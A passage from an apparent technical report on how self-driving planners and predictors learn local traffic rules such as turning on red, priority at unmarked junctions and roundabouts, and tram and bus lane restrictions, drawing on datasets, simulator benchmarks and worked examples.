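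| China | May turn if traffic allows | The other traffic | That the turn is legal at all |
| New York City | Must wait | Signs that permit the turn | That the usual American default does not apply |
| Singapore | Must wait | Signs that permit a left turn | That no sign means no turn |
| Germany | Must wait | The green-arrow plate | That the plate requires a stop first |
| UK and Japan | Must wait | Nothing | The ban itself |

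### Why copying drivers is not enough

Suppose a recording shows a car stopped in the right-hand lane at a red light for nine seconds. In New York City, where turning right on red is generally prohibited, the driver was probably obeying the law. In San Francisco, where it is generally allowed, the driver may have been waiting for a gap in traffic or for a pedestrian to cross, may have seen a sign prohibiting the turn, or may have wanted to go straight. Imitation learning treats all of these cases as the same example of a car that stays stopped at a red light.

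Recorded turns are ambiguous too, because many drivers roll across the line without stopping. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) uses separate labels for turning without a full stop where the turn is legal and for making a prohibited movement on red. Behaviour cloning has no such labels. If most recorded drivers roll into the turn at walking pace, the planner learns to do the same, which is illegal even in American cities that allow the turn.

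Learning about signs in one city can also mislead a planner in another. In San Francisco, a sign about turning on red means that drivers must wait. In New York City, a planner that learned this association without reading the words would wait at the few places where a sign permits turning on red, and would turn illegally everywhere else.

A planner trained only in New York City has the opposite problem, since its training recordings contain very few legal turns on red. *RedLight-VLA* (2026), which trains driving models to follow traffic lights, acknowledges that its method cannot produce a behaviour missing from the recordings. The New York planner would probably wait at red lights in San Francisco too, which is legal but slow.

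### How datasets record the light

To learn the rule from recordings, a model needs the colour of the light when each car turned. The nuPlan dataset contains 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, so it covers places where turning on red is allowed by default and places where it isn't. But Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards learning-based planning* that a program inferred the colour of the lights from the traffic. It marks a path through a junction as green (which includes amber) if cars move along it, red if cars approaching it brake or stand still, and unknown if it detects no cars.

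This method probably records most turns on red as turns on green. If a driver in Boston stops at a red light, waits three seconds and turns right, the program marks the light as red while the car is stopped and as green when it moves through the junction. The program also moves changes to green earlier to allow for drivers' reaction times, so part of the wait may be marked green too.

An illegal turn disappears in the same way. In these labels, cars turn right almost only on green, so a planner trained on them should learn to wait at every red light, whatever the local law. This result could change because the program gives the same colour to parallel paths through a junction, which might correct some false greens or spread them to neighbouring lanes.

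Karnchanachari and colleagues checked the program against about 1,000 hand-labelled frames. It was right for 68.7% of visible lights, compared with 66.4% for an image-based detector not trained on nuPlan, and it recovered 5.2 times as many light states as the detector. They give no separate figure for turning lanes, where errors matter most for this rule. The nuPlan map also has no layer for signs that forbid or permit a turn on red. A model could find those signs only in the camera images, which the public release includes for at most 128 hours of driving.

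The Waymo Open Motion Dataset takes its traffic light states from sensors on Waymo's cars, which mostly capture only the lights facing the car. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that 71.7% of the light states were missing or unknown across more than 360,000 nine-second scenes with traffic lights. Some of the recorded states were also wrong. If they were all correct, somebody would have run a red light in 15.7% of the scenes.

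Yan and colleagues repaired the Waymo data by inferring the lights from traffic, as nuPlan does. They avoided nuPlan's problem by leaving out right-turning cars, which may move on either red or green. Their method uses the speed and acceleration of the other cars and the standard American signal plan, which rules out green lights for conflicting movements. In a simulated junction with known signals, it inferred 96% to 98% of the signal states correctly. The share of Waymo scenes with apparent red-light running fell to 2.9%. If this figure includes right-turning cars, some of those drivers were turning legally.

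The repaired data are much better for studying turns on red, because a right turn no longer causes its own light to be labeled green. The method still assumes that right-turning cars share a light with cars going straight, so it can be wrong where the right turn has its own arrow. The recordings all come from six American cities. New York City is not one of them, so its different default for turns on red never appears in the data.

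Reading the lights directly from images isn't reliable either. Ma and colleagues used a large vision-language model to write their benchmark questions, and misjudged traffic lights were the most common cause of faulty questions, at 42%.

### How simulators score the turn

Simulators could in principle teach or test the rule, but most of their scores either ignore red lights or penalise legal turns. *V-Max* (2025), a framework for training driving models by trial and error, adds a red-light term to the nuPlan score, which lacks one, and sets a planner's score for the scene to zero if the car crosses a junction on red. Bench2Drive, a benchmark with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, multiplies the score by 0.70 for running a red light and by 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026). One version also multiplies it by 0.70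 for driving too slowly, so too much caution can lower the score as much as running a light. None of these red-light penalties has a stated exception for a car that stops, gives way and turns legally.

NAVSIM v2 comes closest to making an exception for turns on red. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025) describes this benchmark, which tests planners on real recordings and on artificial camera views from nearby positions. Crossing the stop line on red multiplies the score by zero, unless the recorded human driver did the same in that scene. The aim is to forgive labelling errors and justified manoeuvres, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle.

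This exception depends on what the recorded driver did, not on whether the turn was legal. A planner gets zero for a legal turn if the human waited, but escapes the penalty for an illegal turn if the human turned too. *WA-JEPA* (2026), which uses the benchmark, describes the exception as covering the original recorded scenes, so a legal turn from one of the artificial positions, where no human drove, would presumably count as a violation.

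Cao and colleagues also compared the NAVSIM score with closed-loop results for 83 planners and found a correlation of 0.89. But they had to leave out the traffic-light term because nuPlan's closed-loop simulation does not support it, so we can't tell from this correlation whether the benchmark scores red lights well.

Waymo's *Sim Agents* challenge, the source of the realism score used in the tests of driving side, instead compares simulated vehicles with recordings of real ones. In the 2025 version, the comparison includes whether each vehicle passed a red light. Simulated drivers who turn on red about as often as real ones should score well. This suits a predictor but is a poor test of whether a planner drives legally, because a planner can score well by copying illegal turns.

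Other studies have adapted these scores without settling the question. *ECoSim* (2026) gives every vehicle full marks for obeying traffic lights because it does not evaluate the lights' states. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) counts a car as breaking the rules if it stays stopped when its direction has a green light. This penalizes one kind of excessive caution, but not waiting at a red light where the car could legally turn.

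A better score would check whether the law allows the turn from that approach, whether the car stopped, and whether it gave way. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* has labels that cover most of these distinctions, but someone still has to find out the local rule before applying them.

Simulators could also be used to train planners under both defaults, with turns on red allowed or banned unless a sign says otherwise. Wu and colleagues' TerraZero simulator already randomises whether left turns at a junction have their own green phase or must give way to oncoming traffic. It currently penalises every turn on red, but they could add a similar switch for whether these turns are allowed and give the planner its setting as an input.

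### What automated cars do at red lights

Little public evidence shows how automated cars handle this rule on real streets. New York City would be the most useful place to study, because a car developed in other American cities has to stop assuming that it may turn on red unless a sign forbids it. But Zipper (2026), in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*, reports that Waymo's pilot of eight vehicles in the city expired on 31 March 2026. In February, Governor Kathy Hochul had withdrawn a proposal to permit commercial services.

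Even if no car in the pilot had turned illegally on red, it would have been hard to tell whether the software had applied the rule or the test operator had stepped in. NYC DOT's *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City* explains that state law requires an operator to be present and ready to take control.

No regulator or company appears to have published a count of legal and illegal turns on red by automated cars. California police records would not provide one, because officers there could not ticket a car with no driver until July 2026. ABC7 News' *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn* (2025) describes officers stopping a driverless car and issuing no citation.

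The few reported incidents at red lights may not involve turning. flyingpenguin's *Tesla Blows Red Light in Robotaxi Competition. Fails Immediately*, a hostile blog post, quotes an account of a Tesla in San Francisco that stopped at a red light and then drove through the junction before the light turned green. If the car went straight on, it disobeyed an ordinary red light, and the incident has no bearing on local rules about turning.

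The same post quotes a report on a US recall of nearly 54,000 Teslas with a feature that let them roll slowly through stop signs. A legal turn on red in the United States also requires a full stop, so regulators would probably not accept rolling into the turn just because many people do it.

### Is it best never to turn on red?

Turning on red where it is illegal is more dangerous than waiting where it is legal. At a red light, people may be crossing in front of the car, and cross traffic may have a green light. Where the law forbids the turn, pedestrians and other drivers have good reason to expect the car to wait, so an illegal turn can injure somebody. Waiting where the turn is legal mostly just delays the car and anyone behind it. American cities began allowing turns on red in the 1970s to keep traffic moving, according to Bay News 9.

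A simple calculation shows how sure a planner should be before it turns. Let q be the probability that the turn is legal, D the cost of a needless wait, and H the expected harm from an illegal turn. Turning is worthwhile only if

qD > (1 − q)H

which means that q must be greater than H/(H + D). If an illegal turn is 50 times as bad as a needless wait, the planner should be more than 98% sure. With the invented rates from the earlier worked example, a planner that simply picks the most common human action would turn once q passed about 55%. The calculation also leaves out the danger that remains in a legal turn, so the true threshold should be higher still.

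Missed signs also matter more in some cities than in others. Suppose a city allows the turn by default but forbids it on 10% of approaches, and the car's camera misses 2% of the signs. The car could make an illegal turn at one red light in 500. In New York City, where a sign must permit the turn, a missed sign only makes the car wait. The car would turn illegally only if it saw a permitting sign that wasn't there or misread another sign as permitting the turn. A company can reduce the danger by adding official lists, such as Cambridge's, to its maps.

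A planner that never turns on red avoids both problems because it does not need to know the default or the signs. Waiting is legal in every place in the table. The planner must still recognise a green arrow. New York's law, for example, does not require drivers to stop when a steady green right arrow is lit, and a car that waits there holds up traffic needlessly.

Adding this policy as a fixed rule is probably better than training the planner to be more cautious. In *RedLight-VLA*, two training methods made a planner less likely to overshoot at red lights but more likely to stop needlessly at green ones. The evidence is limited because the tests were open-loop and the rule-compliance results had no error ranges. A fixed rule that blocks only turns on red would leave the planner's behaviour at green lights unchanged.

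Never turning on red is sensible for a car in an unfamiliar jurisdiction, but it needlessly delays a fleet that drives in San Francisco every day. The company knows where its cars are and can look up the default rule once. For a car that may cross borders, turning only where a sign or plate clearly permits it would be a good compromise. If the car also stops and gives way, this policy is legal everywhere in the table and allows the signed turns in New York City, Singapore and Germany. However, the car will sometimes wait needlessly in the rest of the United States and in China.

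## How does a model learn who must give way at unmarked junctions and roundabouts?

A model can safely wait at an unfamiliar red light, but waiting at a junction without signs or signals doesn't settle who goes first, because the other driver may be waiting too. The model can learn the local order of priority from recordings of local drivers or from a reward that includes the local priority law. If it trains by self-play with a reward only for progress and safety, it will probably learn a workable order, but not necessarily the legal one. No published experiment seems to measure how often a planner or predictor gets the order wrong when it is moved to a country with a different rule.

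### What the law requires

The Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic*, a United Nations treaty, requires drivers in countries with right-hand traffic to give way at junctions to vehicles from the right. It lets countries with left-hand traffic choose their own rule. At junctions without signs, cars from the left have priority in Japan and cars from the right have priority in Australia, according to *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2019). A German planner mirrored for left-hand traffic would therefore give way to the correct side in Japan but the wrong side in Australia.

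Germany's traffic code, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), gives priority to vehicles coming from the right at crossroads and T-junctions. Vehicles leaving a field or forest track have no priority. Drivers who enter the road from a property or across a lowered kerb must avoid endangering anyone already on it. A lowered kerb can therefore reverse who must give way at a side street, and a lane-level map may well omit kerb height.

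Section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code requires drivers to give way to a car that has already entered the junction from another road. If two cars enter at the same time, the one on the left gives way to the one on the right. The same tie-break applies at an all-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign. In Germany, the car from the right has priority even if it would arrive a second after the other car.

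German and California law set opposite priorities at an unmarked T-junction where the side road joins from the right. In Germany, the car coming from the side road goes first. In California, that car must wait for cars on the through road.

Britain has no general rule for who must give way at unmarked junctions. *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, part of the official Highway Code, warns of "unmarked junctions where nobody has priority". These are mostly on side roads and country lanes. Elsewhere, road markings usually determine who gives way, since drivers who emerge across broken white lines must give way to traffic on the main road.

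The usual rule at roundabouts everywhere is to yield to cars already circulating, but the side those cars come from varies by country. Where people drive on the right, traffic circulates anticlockwise, so TxDOT's *How to Drive Through a Roundabout*, a leaflet from the Texas transport department, tells drivers to yield to cars from the left. British roundabouts run clockwise, and *Using the road*, another part of the Highway Code, tells drivers to give priority to traffic from the right unless signs, markings or lights direct otherwise. Some British road markings let traffic in a particular lane enter without giving way.

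Germany has a larger exception. Circulating cars have priority only if a roundabout sign stands below a give-way sign at the entry. A research note by the German parliament (Bundestag, 2019) explains that the ordinary rules apply without these signs. An entering car is always on the right of a circulating one, so the circulating car must give way. Circulating cars must also give way at the large roundabout around the Arc de Triomphe in Paris.

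| Place | Who goes first at an unmarked crossroads | Who goes first at a roundabout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | The car from the right | The circulating car if both signs are there, otherwise the entering car |
| United States (California for crossroads, Texas for roundabouts) | The first car in, or the one from the right in a tie | The circulating car, which comes from the left |
| Britain | Nobody in particular | The circulating car, which comes from the right, unless signs or markings differ |

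A model trained at roundabouts in Texas could learn to yield to cars in the ring or to cars from the left. Both habits produce the same driving there, but only yielding to the ring is safe in Britain, where cars in the ring come from the right. Indicators can also mislead a model. British drivers signal right on the approach if they plan to exit to the right, while German law forbids signalling on entry to a signed roundabout. A predictor trained on British video could treat a German driver's missing signal as evidence about which exit the car will take.

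### Why a reward for safe progress does not decide who goes first

A small game shows that right of way is a convention. Two cars reach an unmarked crossroads at the same moment, and each driver either goes or waits. The right-hand car is the one that the other driver sees on the right, and the other is the left-hand car. The table gives the left-hand car's score first.

| | Right-hand car goes | Right-hand car waits |
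| --- | --- | --- |
| Left-hand car goes | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| Left-hand car waits | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

"Right goes first" is stable because neither driver gains by breaking the rule while the other follows it. The payoff would fall from 2 to 0 for the driver on the right if they waited, and from 1 to −10 for the driver on the left if they went. "Left goes first" is stable for the same reason.

The game also has a mixed solution, in which each driver goes with some probability p. It requires that going and waiting pay equally well:

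2(1 − p) − 10p = p

This gives p = 2/13, or about 15%. Both cars then go in (2/13)², or about 2.4%, of meetings, and both wait in about 72%. Each driver scores 0.15 on average, compared with 1.5 under either convention. Even a driver who always has to wait under a convention scores 1, so either convention is much better than none.

Drivers who can tell which of them is on the right are unlikely to stay at the mixed solution. If cars on the right happen to go 20% of the time, a driver on the left scores 0.2 by waiting and 2 × 0.8 − 10 × 0.2 = −0.4 by going, so drivers on the left learn to wait more often. That makes going more attractive for cars on the right, and the drift continues until cars on the right always go. A small chance difference in the other direction would have led to "left goes first".

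Self-play can drift in the same way. Both conventions give the two cars a total of 3 points, so a reward for progress and safety doesn't favor either one, and chance events early in training may determine which one the cars learn. At real junctions, they could also learn other conventions, such as letting the faster car or the first to arrive go first. Wang and colleagues mixed separately trained copies in one scene, and the copies did cooperate, but they all started from the same cloned planner, which may have given them a common convention.

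A convention that works among copies of the same planner can fail badly among drivers who follow a different one. Suppose a planner that learned "right goes first" meets drivers who follow "left goes first". When the planner is the right-hand car, both cars go, they crash, and it scores −10. When it is the left-hand car, both wait and it scores 0. Its average score falls from 1.5 to −5. Real drivers would brake in time to prevent most of these crashes, so the danger is smaller than this average implies.

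A programmer could add the law to the reward as a penalty k for going first from the left. A small penalty may push early learning toward the legal convention, but the cars can still settle on the wrong one. If right-hand cars always wait, a left-hand car scores 2 − k by going and 0 by waiting, so it keeps going unless k is greater than 2, its full gain from going without the penalty.

In imitation learning, the recorded drivers make the choice, and in Germany they nearly always let the right-hand car go first.

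### Which rules appeared in the Tartu simulator

The self-play study by Sisask and colleagues comes closest to testing this argument. Their map of Tartu has 436 kilometres of lanes and includes roundabouts and residential junctions with priority to the right. In each training episode, 32 vehicles share an area 200 metres square. Vehicles are rewarded for reaching waypoints, following the lane and keeping moving, and penalised for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration and crossing a red light, but they get no reward for giving way.

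The researchers then built test scenes on the same map and judged the driving by hand. The planner they tested had trained for the equivalent of 57 years.

| Rule | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn from the correct lane | 128 scenes that start in the wrong lane | One failure |
| The main road goes first | 63 scenes with a car on each road | The main-road car went first in 41% |
| Stop for a pedestrian waiting at a crossing | 64 scenes | The car stopped in 39% |
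| Let a pedestrian who is crossing go first | The same 64 scenes, with the pedestrian walking | The car did so in 85%, usually by driving past behind the pedestrian |

Using the correct lane was the only one of these rules that the planner learned almost fully without a separate reward. It still had an incentive to follow the rule, because the reward favours staying in line with a lane and a turn from the wrong lane can cross another car's path. However, the planner changed lanes only one to three seconds before a left turn, while for about 90% of right turns it moved over almost at once.

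The pedestrian results are also consistent with the game. A simulated pedestrian who is already walking follows a fixed path whatever the car does, so the car must adapt to do well. When a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, the car is free to go and usually does.

The apparent failure to learn right of way in the main-road test concerns only one form of it. Sisask and colleagues did not test priority to the right, although the map contains junctions where it applies, and they do not report which side the side-road car came from. If the copies had adopted the convention that the car from the right goes first and ignored stop lines, the main-road car would yield whenever the side road was on its right. That would happen in perhaps half of the junction scenes and in every roundabout scene, which is compatible with the observed 59%. Sorting the same 63 scenes by which side the side road was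 on would show whether the planner had adopted this convention, and would take little work.

Sisask and colleagues also ran the planner in the CARLA simulator, where other software drives the surrounding cars. They watched 117 cases in which the planner broke the rule at a stop sign. In 62%, it had nobody to yield to. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place, before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation. Across three sets of test routes, the planner had 15 collisions with other vehicles, two of them because it failed to yield at an all-way stop.

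There were no collisions in Tartu, where copies of the same planner drove both cars, and Sisask and colleagues conclude that their planners rely too heavily on other vehicles cooperating. One would expect this of a planner that learned its convention for giving way among copies of itself, though it also had to cope with unfamiliar maps.

They would consider rewarding correct yielding directly, but have not found a general way for a program to decide whether a car yielded at a stop line. Under the *Convention on Road Traffic*, an international treaty, a driver who must give way may not continue if this might force others to change speed or direction abruptly. A program could start by looking for hard braking by the car with priority.

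However, this check would miss most violations among cooperative copies. The main-road car slows early and gently for the car from the side road, so no car brakes hard even though the wrong one goes first. To catch these violations, the program would have to estimate what would have happened if the main-road car had kept its speed. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) instead writes priority rules in formal logic.

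### What a model can learn from recorded junctions

Recorded drivers follow a local convention about who gives way, and a model can learn it mainly from moments when two cars would have met if neither had given way. Many recordings contain little evidence of it, because a car that crosses an empty junction, or arrives five seconds before anyone else, would do the same under any of the rules.

Even then, a predictor often doesn't need the rule. German law requires a driver who must wait to show in good time that they will, especially by driving at moderate speed. Once the car begins to slow, a predictor can forecast the stop from the car's speed alone. Knowing the rule matters in the second or two before the car slows, when a planner also has the most freedom to choose its own speed.

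*Hierarchical Adaptable and Transferable Networks (HATN) for Driving Behavior Prediction* (2021) shows that a car's speed can indicate whether it will yield. Its model predicts which gap in the traffic a car will move into. The researchers trained it at a junction and used it at a roundabout without further training. In their example, the model predicted that a car would yield once it slowed down, and would go ahead of another car once it sped up. Most predictors do not explicitly forecast who goes first, but the researchers illustrate these forecasts only with individual cases and do not report how often they were wrong.

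Drivers also give up their priority. The traffic code published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz requires them to do so when the situation demands it, but other drivers may rely on this only after reaching an understanding with the driver who yields. That may take only a nod or a wave. Recordings that contain only positions and speeds leave out these signals, so a model trained on them has no information about why the left-hand car went first.

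### Predictors moved between junctions and countries

Researchers usually test such predictors on drone recordings. The inD dataset covers four German junctions without traffic lights, and rounD covers three German roundabouts. INTERACTION includes junctions and roundabouts from the United States, Germany and China. *openDD* (2020) contains only roundabouts and proposes testing predictors both on roundabouts from the training data and on new ones.

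In *Predicting Vehicles Trajectories in Urban Scenarios with Transformer Networks and Augmented Information* (2021), Quintanar, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues moved a predictor between three of these datasets. The predictor observes one vehicle for 3.2 seconds and forecasts its path for the next 4.8 seconds. The table gives the average distance between the forecast and actual positions, both over the whole forecast and at its end. Where the table gives a range, it covers several tests, each on a site kept out of training.

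| Trained on | Tested on | Average error | Error at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other American junctions | American junctions | 2.54–3.27 m | 6.95–8.17 m |
| German junctions | American junctions | 3.12 m | 8.10 m |
| American and German roundabouts | A Chinese roundabout | 4.46 m | 11.65 m |
| American and Chinese roundabouts | A German roundabout | 4.27 m | 11.63 m |
| German roundabouts (rounD) | INTERACTION roundabouts | 3.19 m | 8.34 m |
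| INTERACTION roundabouts | German roundabouts (rounD) | 5.30 m | 14.13 m |
| Other German roundabouts (rounD) | German roundabouts (rounD) | 6.59–6.68 m | 16.71–17.04 m |

At first sight, moving a predictor to another country does not make its forecasts worse. The predictor trained on German junctions did about as well on American junctions as those trained on other American junctions. On the rounD roundabouts, training on INTERACTION even gave better forecasts than training on the other two rounD roundabouts. Quintanar and colleagues call this generalisation excellent.

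We can learn almost nothing about right of way from this result, because the predictor receives no map and no information about other vehicles. It cannot detect a car coming from the right, so it cannot learn who yields. Its errors mostly concern other things, such as a turn forecast in the wrong direction in one example. A predictor trained on junctions also did better on rounD than those trained on other rounD roundabouts. The comparison is uneven too, because the predictors tested on a different dataset were trained on a whole dataset, while the others were trained on part of one.

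A second version of the predictor, which also receives the vehicle's heading, gave different results. Its error at the end of the prediction was 5.66 to 7.16 metres after training on other American junctions and 10.87 metres after training on German ones. Traffic law probably does not explain the gap, since this version receives no information about other cars either. Quintanar and colleagues suspect that the way they processed the headings caused it.

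*SCOUT* (Carrasco, Fernández Llorca and Sotelo, 2021) tested a predictor that takes other road users into account by connecting those within 20 metres of each other. It compared training on inD, which covers junctions, with training on rounD, which covers roundabouts in the same country. On junctions, the error at the end of the forecast rose from 0.52 metres with junction training to 1.02 metres with roundabout training. On roundabouts, it rose from 2.55 metres with roundabout training to 3.45 metres with junction training, although the predictor trained on junctions did better on the two smaller roundabouts.

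Moving to another site in the same country can therefore double the error. Road shape probably explains much of the increase, but the right-of-way rule may change too, since most German roundabouts give priority to circulating cars and the inD junctions have different rules from one another. Carrasco and colleagues report only distances, so their figures cannot separate these effects.

Familiarity with a place also complicates such comparisons. When Quintanar and colleagues trained and tested on different recordings of the same rounD sites, the final error was 4.85 metres, compared with about 17 metres on an unseen site. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) reports a similar effect in camera-based planners. At a wide Boston junction without lane markings, planners trained on drives through that junction followed the same path across it, while one trained without those drives turned right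 and drove off the road. A model tested at a junction it trained on may have memorised it, and it loses this advantage abroad even if the law is the same.

A predictor can also have a small distance error without having learned who must give way. *CARLA-Round* (2026) reports an average error of 0.312 metres on a German roundabout for a predictor trained on 314 simulated trajectories, and 0.187 metres for one trained on real recordings. The paper concludes from these averages that the simulated data taught the predictor to forecast yielding. That may be true, but the average would be low even if the predictor were wrong in the few encounters where two cars competed for the same space. *ROSA* (2026), a predictor for the openDD roundabouts, forecasts a single path for each road user, so it cannot represent both possibilities when an entering car might either go or wait.

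The closest thing to an experiment on yielding customs involves pedestrians. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) moved a simulated pedestrian to traffic in which drivers yield more readily. After further training there, the pedestrian hesitated less and abandoned fewer crossings. The new traffic was also slower and lighter, so the drivers' yielding may not fully explain the improvement.

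None of these studies separates the effect of the rule from the effect of the road's shape, and none reports how often a model predicts that the wrong car will go first. Ma and colleagues wrote questions that keep the scene fixed while changing the law, but none of their six countries is in continental Europe.

An experiment could study one junction before and after the authorities install a give-way sign, which changes who goes first but not the road itself. For each pair of cars that would have met if neither had slowed down, researchers would compare the order a model predicted before either car slowed with the order in which they actually crossed. A model trained on recordings from before the sign was installed should get many of the later encounters wrong, and the share it gets wrong would measure the effect of the rule.

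### A predictor trained on all-way stops at a German junction

An example with invented distances shows how such a mistake could cause a collision. Two residential streets cross at a junction without signs in a German town. An automated car approaches at 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second) and is 25 metres from the path of a car coming from the right. The other car is also travelling at 30 km/h and is 30 metres from the automated car's path. If neither slows, they collide, because the automated car occupies the crossing point from 3.0 to 3.8 seconds and the other car reaches it after 3.6 seconds.

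The predictor learned from recordings of American all-way stops, where nearly every car stopped and the first to arrive usually went first. It forecasts that the car from the right will stop about 4 metres before the automated car's path and let it through. This forecast contains no conflict, so the planner does not change the automated car's speed.

A car that brakes gently, at 2.5 metres per second squared, needs about 14 metres to stop from 30 km/h, so the forecast includes no braking for the first 1.5 seconds and nothing contradicts it during that time. Suppose the system takes another half a second to detect that the car is not slowing. The automated car is then 8.3 metres from the other car's path. It can still stop in 5.8 metres by braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, but half a second later it could not stop in time. With a correct forecast from the start, it could have stopped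 3 metres short of the path by braking at 1.6 metres per second squared.

The other driver's caution could make the prediction worse. A German driver at an unmarked junction must also give way to cars from the right, and so may slow down to look. A predictor trained on all-way stops treats this slowing as the start of a stop, so it assigns a higher probability to a stop just before the other driver sees a clear road and accelerates.

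The predictor would be wrong about the order in only some encounters, because the American tie-break also favours the car from the right. Suppose two cars would get in each other's way whenever they arrive within two seconds of each other, that all such time differences are equally likely, and that drivers treat less than half a second as a tie. The left-hand car then arrives clearly first in 37.5% of encounters (1.5 seconds of the 4-second range). In those encounters it would go first under the American habit but must wait under German law. In the rest, both rules give the same order, although the American predictor would still predict that the right-hand car stops before it goes.

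Even a planner that obeys German law may cause this accident if it gives way only when the forecast paths conflict. Under German law, a driver may rely on another driver giving up priority only after the two have reached an understanding. A forecast doesn't meet that standard, which suggests that the planner should slow down for any car approaching from the right until that car has visibly stopped to let it through. The planner loses some time this way when the other driver was only going to park.

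A predictor improves if it receives the right-of-way order as an input. *Comfortable Priority Handling with Predictive Velocity Optimization for Intersection Crossings* (2023) assumes that other cars hold a constant speed if it has no priority information. With that information, it assumes different patterns of speeding up and slowing down, and it reports better forecasts as long as the other drivers obey the rules. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) uses the junction's right-of-way rule to label which car in each conflicting pair has priority and which must yield, so it only has to forecast whether the yielding driver will accept the gap. An old rule of thumb for stop signs puts the shortest acceptable gap at about six seconds for crossing and four for merging.

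For the German junction, an engineer could supply the German order and keep much of the rest of the model, though the acceptable gaps may differ where nobody has to stop. The labels do not help where the law gives no order, as at an unmarked British crossroads, where neither car has priority. In Germany, if four cars arrive at once from four directions, each has another on its right, so under the pairwise labels all four must wait. One of the drivers has to give up priority with a wave, and a model that sees only positions and speeds cannot recognise this until another car starts to move.

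## Why are tram and bus lane rules hard to learn from recorded driving?

Recordings of bus lanes show some vehicles using the lane and others staying out, but seldom show why. Whether a vehicle may use the lane depends on its type, the time and the text on a small sign, and most public driving datasets leave out at least one of these. Prediction models also learn mostly from cars, whereas trams have their own priority rules, cannot swerve and take longer to stop.

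### How the rules differ between cities

Under Swiss road traffic law, drivers must keep the tracks clear and give way to trams. Germany's traffic code gives trams less priority. Cars on the tracks must let a tram through where possible, and a driver turning across the tracks must wait for trams from both directions. But at a junction without signs or signals, priority to the right applies to trams as well, so a tram coming from a car's left has to give way in Leipzig, while in Zurich it would go first.

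The rules also differ when a tram stops in the street to let passengers on and off. In Germany, a driver may pass on the right at walking pace, but must keep a safe distance from the passengers and wait if necessary. In Melbourne, a driver must stop behind the tram while its doors are open, unless a safety island or something similar separates the cars from the passengers.

Melbourne also has the hook turn, a right turn from the left-hand lane that signs require at some junctions in the city centre. Traffic keeps left in Melbourne, so cars waiting in the middle of the road to turn right would block the trams. Instead, the driver enters the junction on a green light, pulls forward to the far side, and waits. When the lights turn green for the street the driver wants to enter, the car turns right across all the other lanes. A predictor trained on London driving would probably forecast that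 a car in that position will go straight on or turn left.

Each bus lane in London has its own operating hours, and signs show which other vehicles may use it. Licensed taxis, motorcycles and bicycles may use many of the lanes, but minicabs normally may not. Chinese cities have similar lanes. *Driving by the Rules* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) shows a sign that reserves a lane for buses on workdays from 7:00 to 9:00 and from 17:00 to 19:00.

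### Copying the wrong vehicles

In an invented example, 800 private cars, 60 buses and 140 taxis use a road with one ordinary lane and one bus lane during the reserved hours. All the buses and taxis take the bus lane, and so do ten of the cars, illegally. A model that copies all this traffic without telling the vehicle types apart learns that 21% of vehicles use the bus lane, although only 1.25% of private cars do.

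Vehicle size helps only a little in identifying which vehicles may use the lane. Removing every vehicle as long as a bus leaves 940 vehicles, of which 150 (16%) still use the lane, because a taxi is the same size as any other car. A planner that copies only the car that made the recordings avoids this problem if its driver obeyed the rule, but a predictor has to learn from every vehicle.

A planner that picks the most common action would still stay in the ordinary lane on an average day. A planner is more likely to enter the bus lane wrongly in a traffic jam, when most of the vehicles still moving are in that lane. If it has learned to change into the faster lane, it may follow them, and a self-play reward for progress would encourage the same lane change.

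Trams can mislead a model at traffic lights too. Many cities give them separate signals, so a tram may legally cross while the cars beside it have a red light. If the data don't distinguish trams from other vehicles, the tram looks like a vehicle running a red light.

How well private drivers obey bus lane rules also depends on enforcement, which Ma and colleagues list among the ways these rules differ between countries. Where nobody enforces the rules, recordings contain more examples of illegal lane use that a model can copy.

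### The clock and the small print

The Chinese sign bars cars from the lane for 20 of the 168 hours in a week. On a Tuesday, cars may use the lane at 16:55 but not at 17:05, though the street looks the same. A model that isn't given the time can only learn the average of the two situations.

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset doesn't include the time of day. According to Waymo's *Motion*, the timestamps in each scene start at zero, so a model can measure how long ago something happened but can't tell whether it is rush hour. Recordings may also contain too few examples from the restricted hours. In MapDR, Chang and colleagues' dataset of video clips of Chinese traffic signs, about 23% of the clips come from the four hours on this sign, including those recorded on weekends.

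Interpreting "workdays" also requires a calendar. China turns some weekend days into working days to make up for long public holidays, so the day of the week doesn't always determine whether the restriction applies.

The model must read the sign and also work out which lane it governs. Luo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning to Regulate*, give the example of a sign that reserves "the innermost lane" of the main road on workdays from 17:00 to 19:00. The sign may stand well to the side of that lane. The car must also remember the rule after passing the sign. Liang, Chang and colleagues, in *Persistent Autoregressive Mapping with Traffic Rules for Autonomous Driving*, centre their method on this requirement. A car that joins the road between two signs will not have seen the rule until it reaches the next one.

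### Why a tram does not yield like a car

Wrongly predicting that a tram will stop leaves less time to recover than making the same mistake about a car, as described in the previous section. Suppose a tram slows by roughly 1.2 metres per second squared in normal service and 2.8 in an emergency, while a car can manage 8. From 50 km/h, the tram needs about 80 metres to stop in normal service and 34 in an emergency, and the car needs 12.

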